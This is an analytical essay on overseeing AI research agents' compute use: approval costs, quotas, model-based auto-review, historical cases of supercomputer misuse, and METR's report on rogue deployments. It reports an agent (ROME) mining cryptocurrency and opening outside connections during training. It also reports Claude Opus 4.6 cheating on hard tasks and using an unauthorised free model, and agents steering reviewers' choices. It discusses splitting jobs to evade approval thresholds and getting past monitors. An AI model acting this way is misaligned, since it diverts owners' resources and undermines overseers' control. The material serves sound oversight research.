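In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. The researchers concluded that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. They also reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

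The 80% is very probably the share of session time spent waiting for people, although press accounts disagree. The sentence that Pistillo and colleagues quote from the study is about sessions as a whole, and BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* also reports a share of session time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, likewise understood from the study that agents wait for longer than they work. In Fortune, however, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, presents the 80% as the share of session *delays* that come from waiting for people. That could mean much less waiting, because if delays took up half of a session, 80% of them would be only 40% of its time.

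A session that waits 80% of the time could finish in a fifth of the time if it never had to wait, but Anthropic's research wouldn't necessarily go five times faster. An employee with five such agents has, on average, one working at any moment, and she may already be reading and replying as fast as she can. If the measure includes sessions that people leave open overnight, some of the waiting happens while they are asleep.

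The 80% also doesn't mean that chips are idle, because a model waiting for a reply produces no tokens and its chips can serve someone else. Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it does, the reason is delay rather than wasted compute.

The study covers lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers, so the 80% is weak evidence about how long experiments wait for approval. The study is better evidence of how little attention people have left. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. BusinessToday reports that "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein connects this to an old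 idea from safety science, that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. If approving experiments becomes part of that work, it will compete for attention with the agents' other requests.

### When a review costs more than the job

In Anthropic's experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour, each attempt got half an hour on one chip, which costs about $1 at $2 per chip-hour. Having a researcher paid $150 an hour check a proposal for ten minutes would cost $25. Each kind of behaviour took roughly 150 attempts, so people would have spent 25 hours reviewing about $150 worth of training. This is probably why Chen and colleagues had another model do the reviewing.

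In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, a public project that uses even shorter experiments. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on a single GPU, keeps the change if the model has improved, and repeats. At $2 per GPU-hour, each run costs about 17 cents. The agent can do up to 12 runs an hour, or almost a hundred in a night, and is meant to work while its owner sleeps. The fixed running time acts as a compute quota for each experiment.

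At the other extreme, 1,000 GPUs for ten hours cost $20,000, so the $25 review adds about 0.1%. Somewhere between these cases, a review starts to pay for itself. If a reviewer catches a costly mistake with probability *q*, and the mistake would waste the whole job, a review is worth its price when

$$q \times \text{cost of the job} > \text{cost of the review}$$

If *q* is one in twenty and a review costs $25, the threshold is $500. It would be higher if review caused a serious delay and lower if the agents were more careless. OpenAI's agents still launched training runs successfully without help in only 35% of cases, so *q* may be well above one in twenty for that task, though many of those failures may have wasted very little compute.

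This calculation includes only money. A developer that also worries about misaligned agents would want to review some jobs below the threshold, because a cheap job can still do harm.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon* as a measure of how large a budget is worth giving to an agent that works alone. It is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. The definition assumes that agents do well at first and then run out of ideas faster than people, which METR thinks is true of current agents.

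METR uses the example of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100s as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had a model estimate the effort behind every record. The resulting estimate was about 16 hours of human work for each 1% improvement, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

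METR then started agents from a record set in March 2026. Each had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on experiments and its own inference. The agents could run experiments in parallel without anyone approving individual runs, and could score their solutions as often as they liked.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR retested their final code. Four newer models had expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a total improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and an improvement of about 1%.

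These horizons depend heavily on the estimate for humans. If a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's result is a lower bound on what developers now have, because both companies have since released stronger models. It also excludes the most common arrangement, in which a person and an agent work together.

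How the agents spent the money may be more informative than the horizons. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks much of this spending was inefficient because the agents always had chips available. The two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would reject others as brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target score.

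Reviewing each of the 650 variants for ten minutes would have taken a person 108 hours and cost about $16,000, more than the whole run, so requiring approval for every job would have made no sense. It was also a mistake to let the agent continue to $10,000 after it had found most of what it was going to find. A smaller quota, renewed only after a person had read the results, would probably have prevented most of the waste and taken a few hours of work.

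### Models that approve other models' actions

In Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review, one model decides whether another model's action can go ahead, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a person's approval. These systems mostly deal with small steps, such as running a command or changing a file. But an agent can start a large training run with a single command, so a system meant to approve commands may also be approving the use of compute.

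People also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's data from early 2026 on users of Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They had partly switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The data cover users in general rather than Anthropic's researchers, and a mistake in a web application costs less than a failed training run. Still, the pattern is consistent with approval of experiments loosening too.

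People check very little of agents' work for signs of misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. For OpenAI, they infer that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of coding work reached a human reviewer. These figures cover only dedicated safety reviews after the fact, so they don't measure how often a researcher reads an agent's plan and approves the experiment before giving it any chips.

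Automated approval has its own weaknesses. A monitor that blocks one action usually leaves the agent free to try another way, and users can change which kinds of action it blocks. A monitor may also miss the same problems as the agent it is checking, especially if both run on the same model. Apollo Research has tested auto mode and auto-review by planting failures of varying severity in real agent work and measuring which ones the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues, also at Apollo, say that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review work after the monitors.

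### Decisions reserved for people

A company that requires human approval only for large jobs has to decide where to set the threshold, and Epoch AI's list of research tasks can help. Its six categories correspond to parts of the research cycle. One of them, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, keeping clusters healthy and keeping models available to customers. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever it thought AI might automate the two parts at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that require research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method.

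Under this scheme, rescuing a failing run and deciding to repeat it at ten times the size are different tasks, though one researcher might do both in an afternoon. An agent could have full authority to rescue the run but none to decide on the larger one. Pistillo and colleagues observe that the list also includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of compute to a project. It does not include decisions mainly about safety, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company that used the list to choose which decisions to reserve for people would have to add the safety decisions itself.

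Epoch AI warns that the list is a first attempt and that its ratings are subjective. The list also describes research as people do it now. Agents may not need to write memos to each other, and they may develop ways of allocating chips that don't resemble any task on the list.

Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees seem to make the biggest decisions now, but that may change. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said in its amended registration statement, filed on 2 November, that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research. It hasn't said which decisions.

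This is a weak commitment, since "considering" allows Anthropic to do nothing and "certain decisions" could mean almost anything. It suggests that Anthropic had no general rule of this kind for research in November, though individual teams may have had their own. It also shows that the company thinks the question is important enough to mention to investors.

### Who is really deciding

Requiring people to approve large jobs helps only if they sometimes refuse. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone who knows much less than the subordinate who prepares the options may have formal authority but little real authority.

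An Anthropic study, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), tested something similar with experts making judgement calls about research. The experimenters secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favour. According to Pistillo and colleagues, participants chose that option 86% of the time.

This result is less worrying if people would often have chosen the agent's favoured option anyway. If there were two options and people would otherwise have split evenly, the agents changed at least 36 choices in every hundred. If people would have picked the favoured option 80% of the time without the agent, the agents may have changed only six. The agents had also been told to push an option, so the result measures how much they can influence people's choices, not how often they try to.

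An agent can influence which experiments a person approves without saying anything false, and some of this influence is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent gives its researcher two proposals for using 1,000 GPUs, one with a clear pilot result and a tidy cost estimate, and the other with neither. She will usually choose the first, and she will usually be right to. If the agent wanted the first project to win, it would only need to put more effort into that proposal.

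Developers can test whether approval works. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how often reviewers reject them. American airports do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto baggage scanner screens. The results would probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform, since people are more careful when they suspect a test. Even so, a reviewer who approved nearly every planted proposal would be delaying experiments while catching few flawed ones.

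### Quotas

A quota limits how much compute an agent can use even when nobody is watching, which matters because stopping an agent takes time. In an incident at OpenAI in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. On 1,000 GPUs, that delay would cost about $5,600 in compute. A quota of 500 GPU-hours would have stopped a job of that size after half an hour.

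The size of the quota should depend on the agent. According to Pistillo and colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October 2026, identifies an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. On this view, an agent that only tests filter strengths for a researcher could have a large quota, because the researcher has already decided what to use the chips for. An agent that chooses its own questions should have a smaller quota or more frequent reviews, even if it is better at research.

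Unlike approval of each experiment, small quotas can add up to a large budget that no manager decided to grant. Suppose Anthropic let each of its 30,000 agents spend $500 a week on experiments without asking, the threshold used in the earlier calculation. Together the agents could spend $15 million a week, or $780 million a year, which is around 8% of what the company's experimental compute probably costs at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026. A company that uses quotas therefore also needs a limit for each project and one for all its agents together.

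An agent can also split a large job into small ones to stay below the threshold for approval. Not every job allows this, because training a large model takes many connected chips at once, but running copies of a model splits up very easily. Random checks are a fairly good defence. If a person inspects 1% of jobs, the chance that she sees at least one of *k* improper jobs is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

If 1% of jobs were inspected at random, an agent that diverted $200,000 in pieces of $500 would need 400 jobs, and there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them would be inspected. At $25 per inspection, the checks would add an average of 25 cents to the cost of each job. The calculation assumes that the sample is truly random and that the agents can't influence it. The reviewer also has to recognise an improper job, and an agent that can lead people to its preferred option may be able to make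 such a job look like ordinary research.

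## Scientists and engineers who misused their institutions' computers

An agent with a compute quota is much like a scientist with an account on a university supercomputer. For both, someone approved the access for a purpose, and nobody reads each job before it starts. Scientists and engineers have had such accounts for decades, and their institutions have caught a few of them using the machines for something else. In four known cases, they mined cryptocurrency. In a fifth, at the Chinese company ByteDance, an intern interfered with a colleague's model training.

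Currencies such as bitcoin issue new coins through mining. Computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and receives coins. The puzzle is designed to take a lot of computation, so a miner's expected winnings depend on her share of all miners' computing power. Mining suits someone using an institution's computers without permission because the work splits easily across many machines and earns coins without needing a customer.

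### Bitcoin and dogecoin on university machines

The National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014) describes the most expensive of the four mining cases. The NSF pays for much of the academic research in the United States, including supercomputers, and its Inspector General investigates misuse of the money. A researcher with access to NSF-funded machines at two universities mined bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000 using more than $150,000 of computer time, at least 15 times what the bitcoins were worth.

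The researcher said he had been running tests, but neither university had authorised any, and both concluded that he had used their systems without permission. Both noted that he had connected remotely and might have tried to hide what he was doing, in one case by going through a mirror site in Europe. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him across the federal government. The Inspector General learned of the mining from reports it received, but did not publish the dates or say what research the account was for.

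The Harvard case, from February 2014, is much less well documented. *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*, in the Harvard Crimson, is based on an internal email from the assistant dean for research computing. According to the email, someone had set up a dogecoin mining operation on the university's Odyssey cluster, "consuming significant resources in order to participate in a mining contest". Dogecoin, a bitcoin imitation, was worth about a tenth of a cent per coin at the time. The person, identified only as a member of the Harvard community, permanently lost access to all of Harvard's research computing.

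Someone used Harvard's Odyssey cluster to mine cryptocurrency, according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014). The cluster had 14,000 processor cores, used mainly for research in science and technology. Harvard didn't say how much it lost or how it found the mining. At an invented price of one cent per core-hour, the whole cluster's time was worth about $24,000 a week, but the miner used an unknown part of it. The only figure for the gain is a guess by a Harvard postdoc who had invested in dogecoin. He thought several days of mining could have brought in hundreds of dollars, perhaps thousands. He also pointed out that the mining reward was about to fall and that investors expected the price to double, which made that week a tempting time to mine.

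### A nuclear laboratory and a science agency

In February 2018, the nuclear research institute in Sarov, a closed city in Russia, reported "an attempt at unauthorized use" of its equipment for personal needs, including cryptocurrency mining, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*. The institute has some of the country's most powerful supercomputers, on a network isolated from the internet. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reported that the engineers were discovered when they connected a supercomputer to the internet.

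Three employees mined bitcoin from May to September 2017, mostly at night and on computers that nobody was using, according to court materials cited in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). That article puts the damage at $17,700. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) puts it at more than a million roubles, or about $15,600, so the two figures are probably the same sum. Neither outlet reports how much bitcoin the group obtained.

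One of the three got three years and three months in a penal colony for offences that included illegal access to computer information and spreading a harmful program. Another received a four-year suspended sentence, and the third had to pay 450,000 roubles, about $7,000. These are harsh penalties for damage worth about an eighth of what the NSF researcher used. The reason may be that opening a nuclear weapons laboratory's network to the internet endangers much more than computer time.

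Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, hired a contractor in January 2018 to work on data archiving and software support. By February he was mining cryptocurrency on two of its supercomputers. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) estimates that he made about A$9,400 and cost the agency at least A$76,000. The machines were meant for work such as climate modelling, medical research and pulsar signal analysis.

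CSIRO noticed that its systems were seriously impaired and called the police, who searched the contractor's home in March 2018 and took a laptop and a phone. CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers*, which relies on a newspaper report, dates the search and an arrest to February. The contractor pleaded guilty two years later to modifying data without authorisation. In September 2020, a court sentenced him to 15 months, which he could serve in the community, with 300 hours of unpaid work.

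### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. He had worked in its commercialisation technology team, which does research on generating images and video. The case became public that October, when people claimed on Chinese social media that he had planted malicious code in the company's AI training system and caused up to $10 million in damage, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to other posts, 8,000 GPUs were affected. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated.

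ByteDance's own accusation was narrower. According to TechNode (2024), the company said the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. It said this had disrupted one research project but no official product or other business. It sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that Chinese companies often sue employees, but rarely sue interns or seek so much money.

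A Beijing court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of its claim, and ordered the intern to forfeit his pay. The court found a breach of contract, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, which relays a Bloomberg report. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

The former intern said on a podcast that month that another intern had been taking more than his share of the chips and stopping other people's jobs, and that the team's leader had done nothing about it. He said he therefore had an OpenAI model write a program that stopped or froze the other intern's jobs so that colleagues could use the chips. He did this about five times in about ten days, according to DoNews (2026). He accepts that it was wrong and that he should pay what the court ordered, but denies sabotaging the training system or fighting for compute for himself.

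Former colleagues responded with a long document that contradicts him on nearly every point. They allege that the interference lasted from March to 30 July and affected two projects. One used about a hundred GPUs, and the other, a video model important to the company's strategy, used several hundred. According to Huxiu's (2026) summary of their account, engineers in China and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock for more than two months, looking for hardware and software faults. They say that the interference left chips idle instead of freeing them for others, and that he knew where the engineers would look next because he attended the daily meetings about the failures. The access records pointed to him after an engineer found altered code while checking one machine that kept failing.

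These are allegations from one side of a bitter dispute. 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news outlet, checked the public profiles of three people who had signed the document. All three had been interns at ByteDance, and two were joint first authors on the video project. This is decent evidence that people who were there wrote the document, but it doesn't establish that they are right about who caused each failure. The former intern had not answered the detailed allegations by mid-October.

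The size of the loss depends heavily on the disputed dates. Suppose 400 GPUs were affected and a GPU-hour cost $2. Five stoppages that each wasted five hours would cost $20,000, while two months without usable results would cost about $1.15 million. The second figure is close to what ByteDance claimed, although its claim may include other costs, such as the engineers' time. The court awarded about $70,000, which falls between the two, but an award for breach of contract isn't necessarily an estimate of the wasted GPU-hours.

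### Loss and gain

| Case | Duration | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded supercomputers | Not published | Over $150,000 | $8,000 to $10,000 |
| Harvard | Probably days | Not published | Hundreds or thousands of dollars, as a guess |
| Sarov | May to September 2017 | Over 1 million roubles | Not published |
| CSIRO | January to February 2018 | At least A$76,000 | About A$9,400 |
| ByteDance | Disputed, from ten days to nearly five months | 8 million yuan claimed, 500,000 awarded | No known financial gain |

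Only two of the mining cases have official figures for both loss and gain. The NSF researcher gained at most 7% of the value of the computer time, and the CSIRO contractor about 12%. The other two miners probably got poor returns too, because supercomputers built for science are poor at mining. By 2014, most bitcoin miners used chips designed only for mining, which were far cheaper to mine with than ordinary processors.

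The losses may be overstated, since they depend on how an institution values its machines. The loss is the full price of the time if a supercomputer would otherwise have run a climate model, but mainly electricity and wear if it would have been idle at night, as at Sarov. A frontier developer's chips are seldom idle for long in a shortage, so the full rental price is usually a fair measure of the loss from diverting them.

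People make these terrible exchanges because someone else pays for the compute. A person who thinks only of money has a reason to mine if

$$g > d \times s$$

where *g* is the gain, *d* is the chance of being caught and *s* is the cost of the punishment to that person. The institution's loss doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. If the CSIRO contractor would have paid A$100,000 to avoid a conviction, mining for A$9,400 made sense only if he put his chance of being caught below about 9%. Perhaps he did, or perhaps he never thought about it.

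At the recovery rates of these two cases, an agent that diverted $200,000 of experimental compute and turned it into cryptocurrency would end up with between $10,000 and $25,000, so a compute budget is a poor source of cash. A misaligned agent might not need cash, though, and it would avoid this loss if it used the chips directly, for example to run copies of itself. The human cases therefore provide little evidence about AI systems that want compute, although they are reassuring about those that want money.

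In September 2024, an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of an AI games department's training data and models from his employer's servers, which led to a criminal case in Beijing. He said he thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors concluded that he was making room for an outsider's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's chips, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). The company had told his department that its access to these servers was ending, but his old password still worked. The deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

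### The cases nobody found

These cases are a biased sample because everyone in them was caught. CSIRO found its cryptocurrency miner because the machines were running poorly, and Sarov's engineers reportedly connected an isolated computer to the internet. Someone who used 1% of a cluster for a month and called it a calibration test might never have been noticed. Undetected misuse may therefore be smaller in scale and more careful than these cases, and nobody knows how common it is.

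Institutions also have good reasons to deal with such cases quietly. The Harvard case is public because a student newspaper obtained an email, and the officials it contacted declined to comment. A company that loses a few thousand dollars of chip time to an employee may simply fire him.

In the cases where we know how the misuse was discovered, people noticed a side effect: a slow system, a forbidden connection or a machine that kept failing. Nobody is reported to have caught it by checking whether a job was good research. Side effects get harder to see as budgets grow. The NSF researcher's $150,000 would be less than a thousandth of a $200 million grant to agents, and a developer could easily lose that much to ordinary failed runs.

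### How far agents resemble these people

The comparison with AI research agents is strongest on access. Everyone in the five main cases had been given legitimate access to their institution's systems for their work, though some then exceeded it. A research agent would also start with legitimate access, so security that keeps outsiders away does little to stop either from misusing the computers.

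The comparison also holds for the difficulty of judging specialised work. "I was running tests" is a plausible explanation from a scientist for a strange job on a supercomputer, and the universities could reject it only because they knew which tests they had authorised. Misconduct is even easier to hide in machine learning, because runs often fail for innocent reasons. If the ByteDance engineers' account is right, a team of specialists spent months looking for a technical fault when a person was causing the failures. A developer that asks agents to diagnose failed runs could put a misaligned agent in the position the engineers describe, helping to investigate its own interference.

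The comparison between people and AI agents is weaker for motives and punishments. People steal compute for money, and fear of prison or a ruined career deters most people who might do it. An agent has no bank account and no career to lose, though one agent, ROME, still mined cryptocurrency during its training. A developer can shut an agent down, retrain it or take away its chips, but the threat of this would deter the agent only if it cared what happened to it afterwards.

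A bigger difference is that copies of a model may all behave the same way. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse a compute budget. A company with 30,000 employees would have about three such people, and they would probably not know about each other. Now suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a given model would misuse its budget, and the company runs 30,000 copies. The expected number of offenders is still three, but the actual number would probably be either zero or close to 30,000. This exaggerates the contrast, because copies with different instructions won't all behave the same way. Still, the Sarov group had to find three people willing to trust each other with a crime, while copies of a model might act alike without any agreement.

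Agents can also use up a budget much faster. The CSIRO contractor took up to two months to cost his employer A$76,000. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a job on 1,000 GPUs would use $150,000, the NSF researcher's total, in about 55 hours. A company that checks its compute bills monthly would find out weeks too late.

Developers have a large advantage over these institutions because they can record everything an agent does. The Australian police had to seize a laptop and a phone, and the prosecutors in Beijing relied partly on the engineer's messages to the outsider. An agent's commands and messages, and much of the reasoning behind them, normally pass through systems that the developer controls. But somebody has to read the records and know what to look for. According to the former colleagues at ByteDance, access records from the period of the failures pointed to the intern, but they became useful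 only after an engineer had found the right machine.

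## AI agents that used compute without permission

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a coding agent called ROME, describes how an agent in training used some of its developers' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. The developers, teams affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, first learned that something was wrong from a firewall, even though developers can record nearly everything their agents do. This appears to be the only public report of an AI agent misusing compute in the same way as the engineers at Sarov and the contractor at CSIRO.

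### How ROME came to mine cryptocurrency

ROME is based on Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models that anyone can download. The team trained it to do programming work over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and fixing whatever failed. They trained it first on over a million recorded examples, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could score. The agent worked on each task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to contain the effects of its code.

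The team started with about 60,000 candidate tasks and kept around 2,000 of moderate difficulty. The agent earned a reward only if its code passed every test for the task, and it couldn't see the tests while it worked. The software that manages the sandboxes can run tens of thousands of them at once, so people couldn't have monitored the agent's work as it happened.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team training the agent suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which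 the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent taking the steps that led to it. In one case, the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. None of its tasks required the connection or the mining.

The team then went through its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of the operators' rules, and behaviour that people can't trust or audit, such as hiding a side objective. It built new training tasks with traps, such as a code-editing task in which changing protected system files looks like a convenient shortcut. It also produced example solutions that avoid the traps and used them in later training. The remedy is sensible, but the account of the incident doesn't include a count of violations before and after, so readers can't tell how well it worked.

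### What is missing from the account

The team's biggest omission is how much compute the mining used. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs mining for twelve hours would have cost about $260, while 1,000 GPUs mining for a week would have cost about $460,000. Either would fit the team's description. The team also doesn't name the cryptocurrency or say who controlled the wallet, the account that would have received any coins.

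The team describes the incident in a section on training data and refers only to "the agent", so the agent could have been an early version of ROME. The team also doesn't explain how the agent's code could reach a GPU, which ordinary programming tasks seldom need.

Nobody outside the team appears to have confirmed what happened. The team had little reason to invent an embarrassing story, but it could have misread the evidence. Public software packages sometimes contain hidden mining programs. If the agent installed one while setting up a project, its actions would still have led to the mining, and the timestamps would match equally well. This is less likely because the team drew its tasks from popular, actively maintained projects, and a hidden miner might not explain all the other violations. Excerpts from the logs would probably settle the question.

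### Side effect or resource seeking

The team calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. This phrase combines two different explanations, since an instrumental action serves some further goal and a side effect does not.

The side-effect explanation has to account for why training didn't remove a useless habit. In the simplest version of the team's training method, every action in a successful attempt becomes more likely. Suppose the agent mines in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and succeeds with probability *r*₁ when it mines and *r*₀ when it doesn't. The average push that training gives towards mining is then proportional to

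$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$$

Mining doesn't help code pass tests, so the agent's success rate when it mines, *r*₁, should be no higher than its rate when it doesn't, *r*₀, and the reward can't have directly taught the agent to mine. But the reward would also barely discourage mining. If the agent mines in 1% of attempts and succeeds in 38% of those, compared with 40% of the others, the push is about −0.0002. A habit that appears in half of all attempts and raises success by 20 percentage points gets a push of 0.05, about 250 times as strong. A rare, useless habit could therefore last through a lot of training. The team's actual method assigns credit more finely, to each stretch of work that ends in a tool call, but it rewards the same outcome.

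The agent may have learned to mine cryptocurrency from public code, which includes plenty of mining software. Training also rewards persistent and wide-ranging use of tools, and the agent may have carried this habit over to commands that had nothing to do with its task.

The resource-seeking explanation is that the agent mined cryptocurrency because money is useful for many goals. Instrumental convergence predicts actions like mining and opening a connection to the outside world. But to benefit from the coins, the agent would have needed a way to keep and spend them after the episode ended, and the team reports no plan to do so. Mining would also have wasted most of the value of the compute the agent already had, as it did in the human cases.

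The side-effect explanation therefore seems more likely, though the evidence is thin. A log in which the agent considered what it could do with the coins would be strong evidence for the other explanation. Under both explanations, the agent diverted compute from the owner of the chips.

### METR's pilot at four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, and how well it would hold up against the companies' security. The report covers the period from 16 February to 16 March.

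Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed companies rather than single models, it can repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a new model release.

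METR divided its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the companies' safeguards).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its work from March to June, found that the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video and transcript from a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, adds that Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance when METR asked them to distinguish effective from ineffective plans for defeating the company's monitoring.

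The evidence on motive is mostly about cheating. On a sufficiently hard version of one METR programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. Developers report much lower rates in their own tests. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, because cheating becomes this common only on very hard or impossible tasks. That explanation is less reassuring for research than for ordinary programming, since many research tasks are very hard and some turn out to be impossible.

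METR also looked at the incentives the companies' training creates, the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments with models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure how prone a model is to misbehave, or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

### Compute as a motive

80,000 Hours argues that limits on compute were the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Agents usually have a fixed compute allowance for each task. An agent that took more would be more likely to finish the task, and training has taught it to try hard to finish, or at least to appear to finish it.

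One task required Opus 4.6 to use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus acknowledged in its reasoning that the task called for GPT-3.5, but also noted that the scorer would check only its output. It then searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that model instead. It used compute outside its grant, though very little, to complete the task it had been assigned.

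Nothing in that incident suggests that the agent was gathering resources for its own purposes. METR writes that, outside artificial scenarios, it is "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power". METR was well placed to hear of such cases because it studied incidents from published reports, from its own tests and from companies that described them in private. It defines overreach as knowingly going beyond what the user intended, which includes acquiring or using resources that were not meant for the agent.

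An agent that hid its work well would leave nothing to report, so "not aware" doesn't mean that it never happened. But these agents were bad at hiding things, so the absence of reports is fairly good evidence that it didn't happen with the models of early 2026. The absence of reports will be weaker evidence as agents get better at stealth.

### Small, but how small

On opportunity, METR judged that monitoring the agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the best models still needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. Real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, although their quality varied. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. He concluded that such a model would need to take many actions to achieve anything substantial, and that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

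METR concluded that agents at the time "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that the agents couldn't have made them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. 80,000 Hours is less careful than METR, dropping the "plausibly" and presenting small rogue deployments as something models can now start. METR's conclusion doesn't mean that any agent started one.

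The 80,000 Hours account gives two indications of how much compute "small" might mean. At Anthropic, Rein found that a rogue agent might obtain enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. More generally, agents could get roughly as much compute as their human user could access.

If one copy of a frontier model needs 8 to 32 GPUs, which is a guess, running it at $2.74 per GPU-hour would cost about $500 to $2,100 a day, or $11,000 to $44,000 over three weeks. If the user could access 1,000 GPUs, three weeks of them would be worth about $1.4 million. Several agents could share one copy of the model, because it can answer many requests at once.

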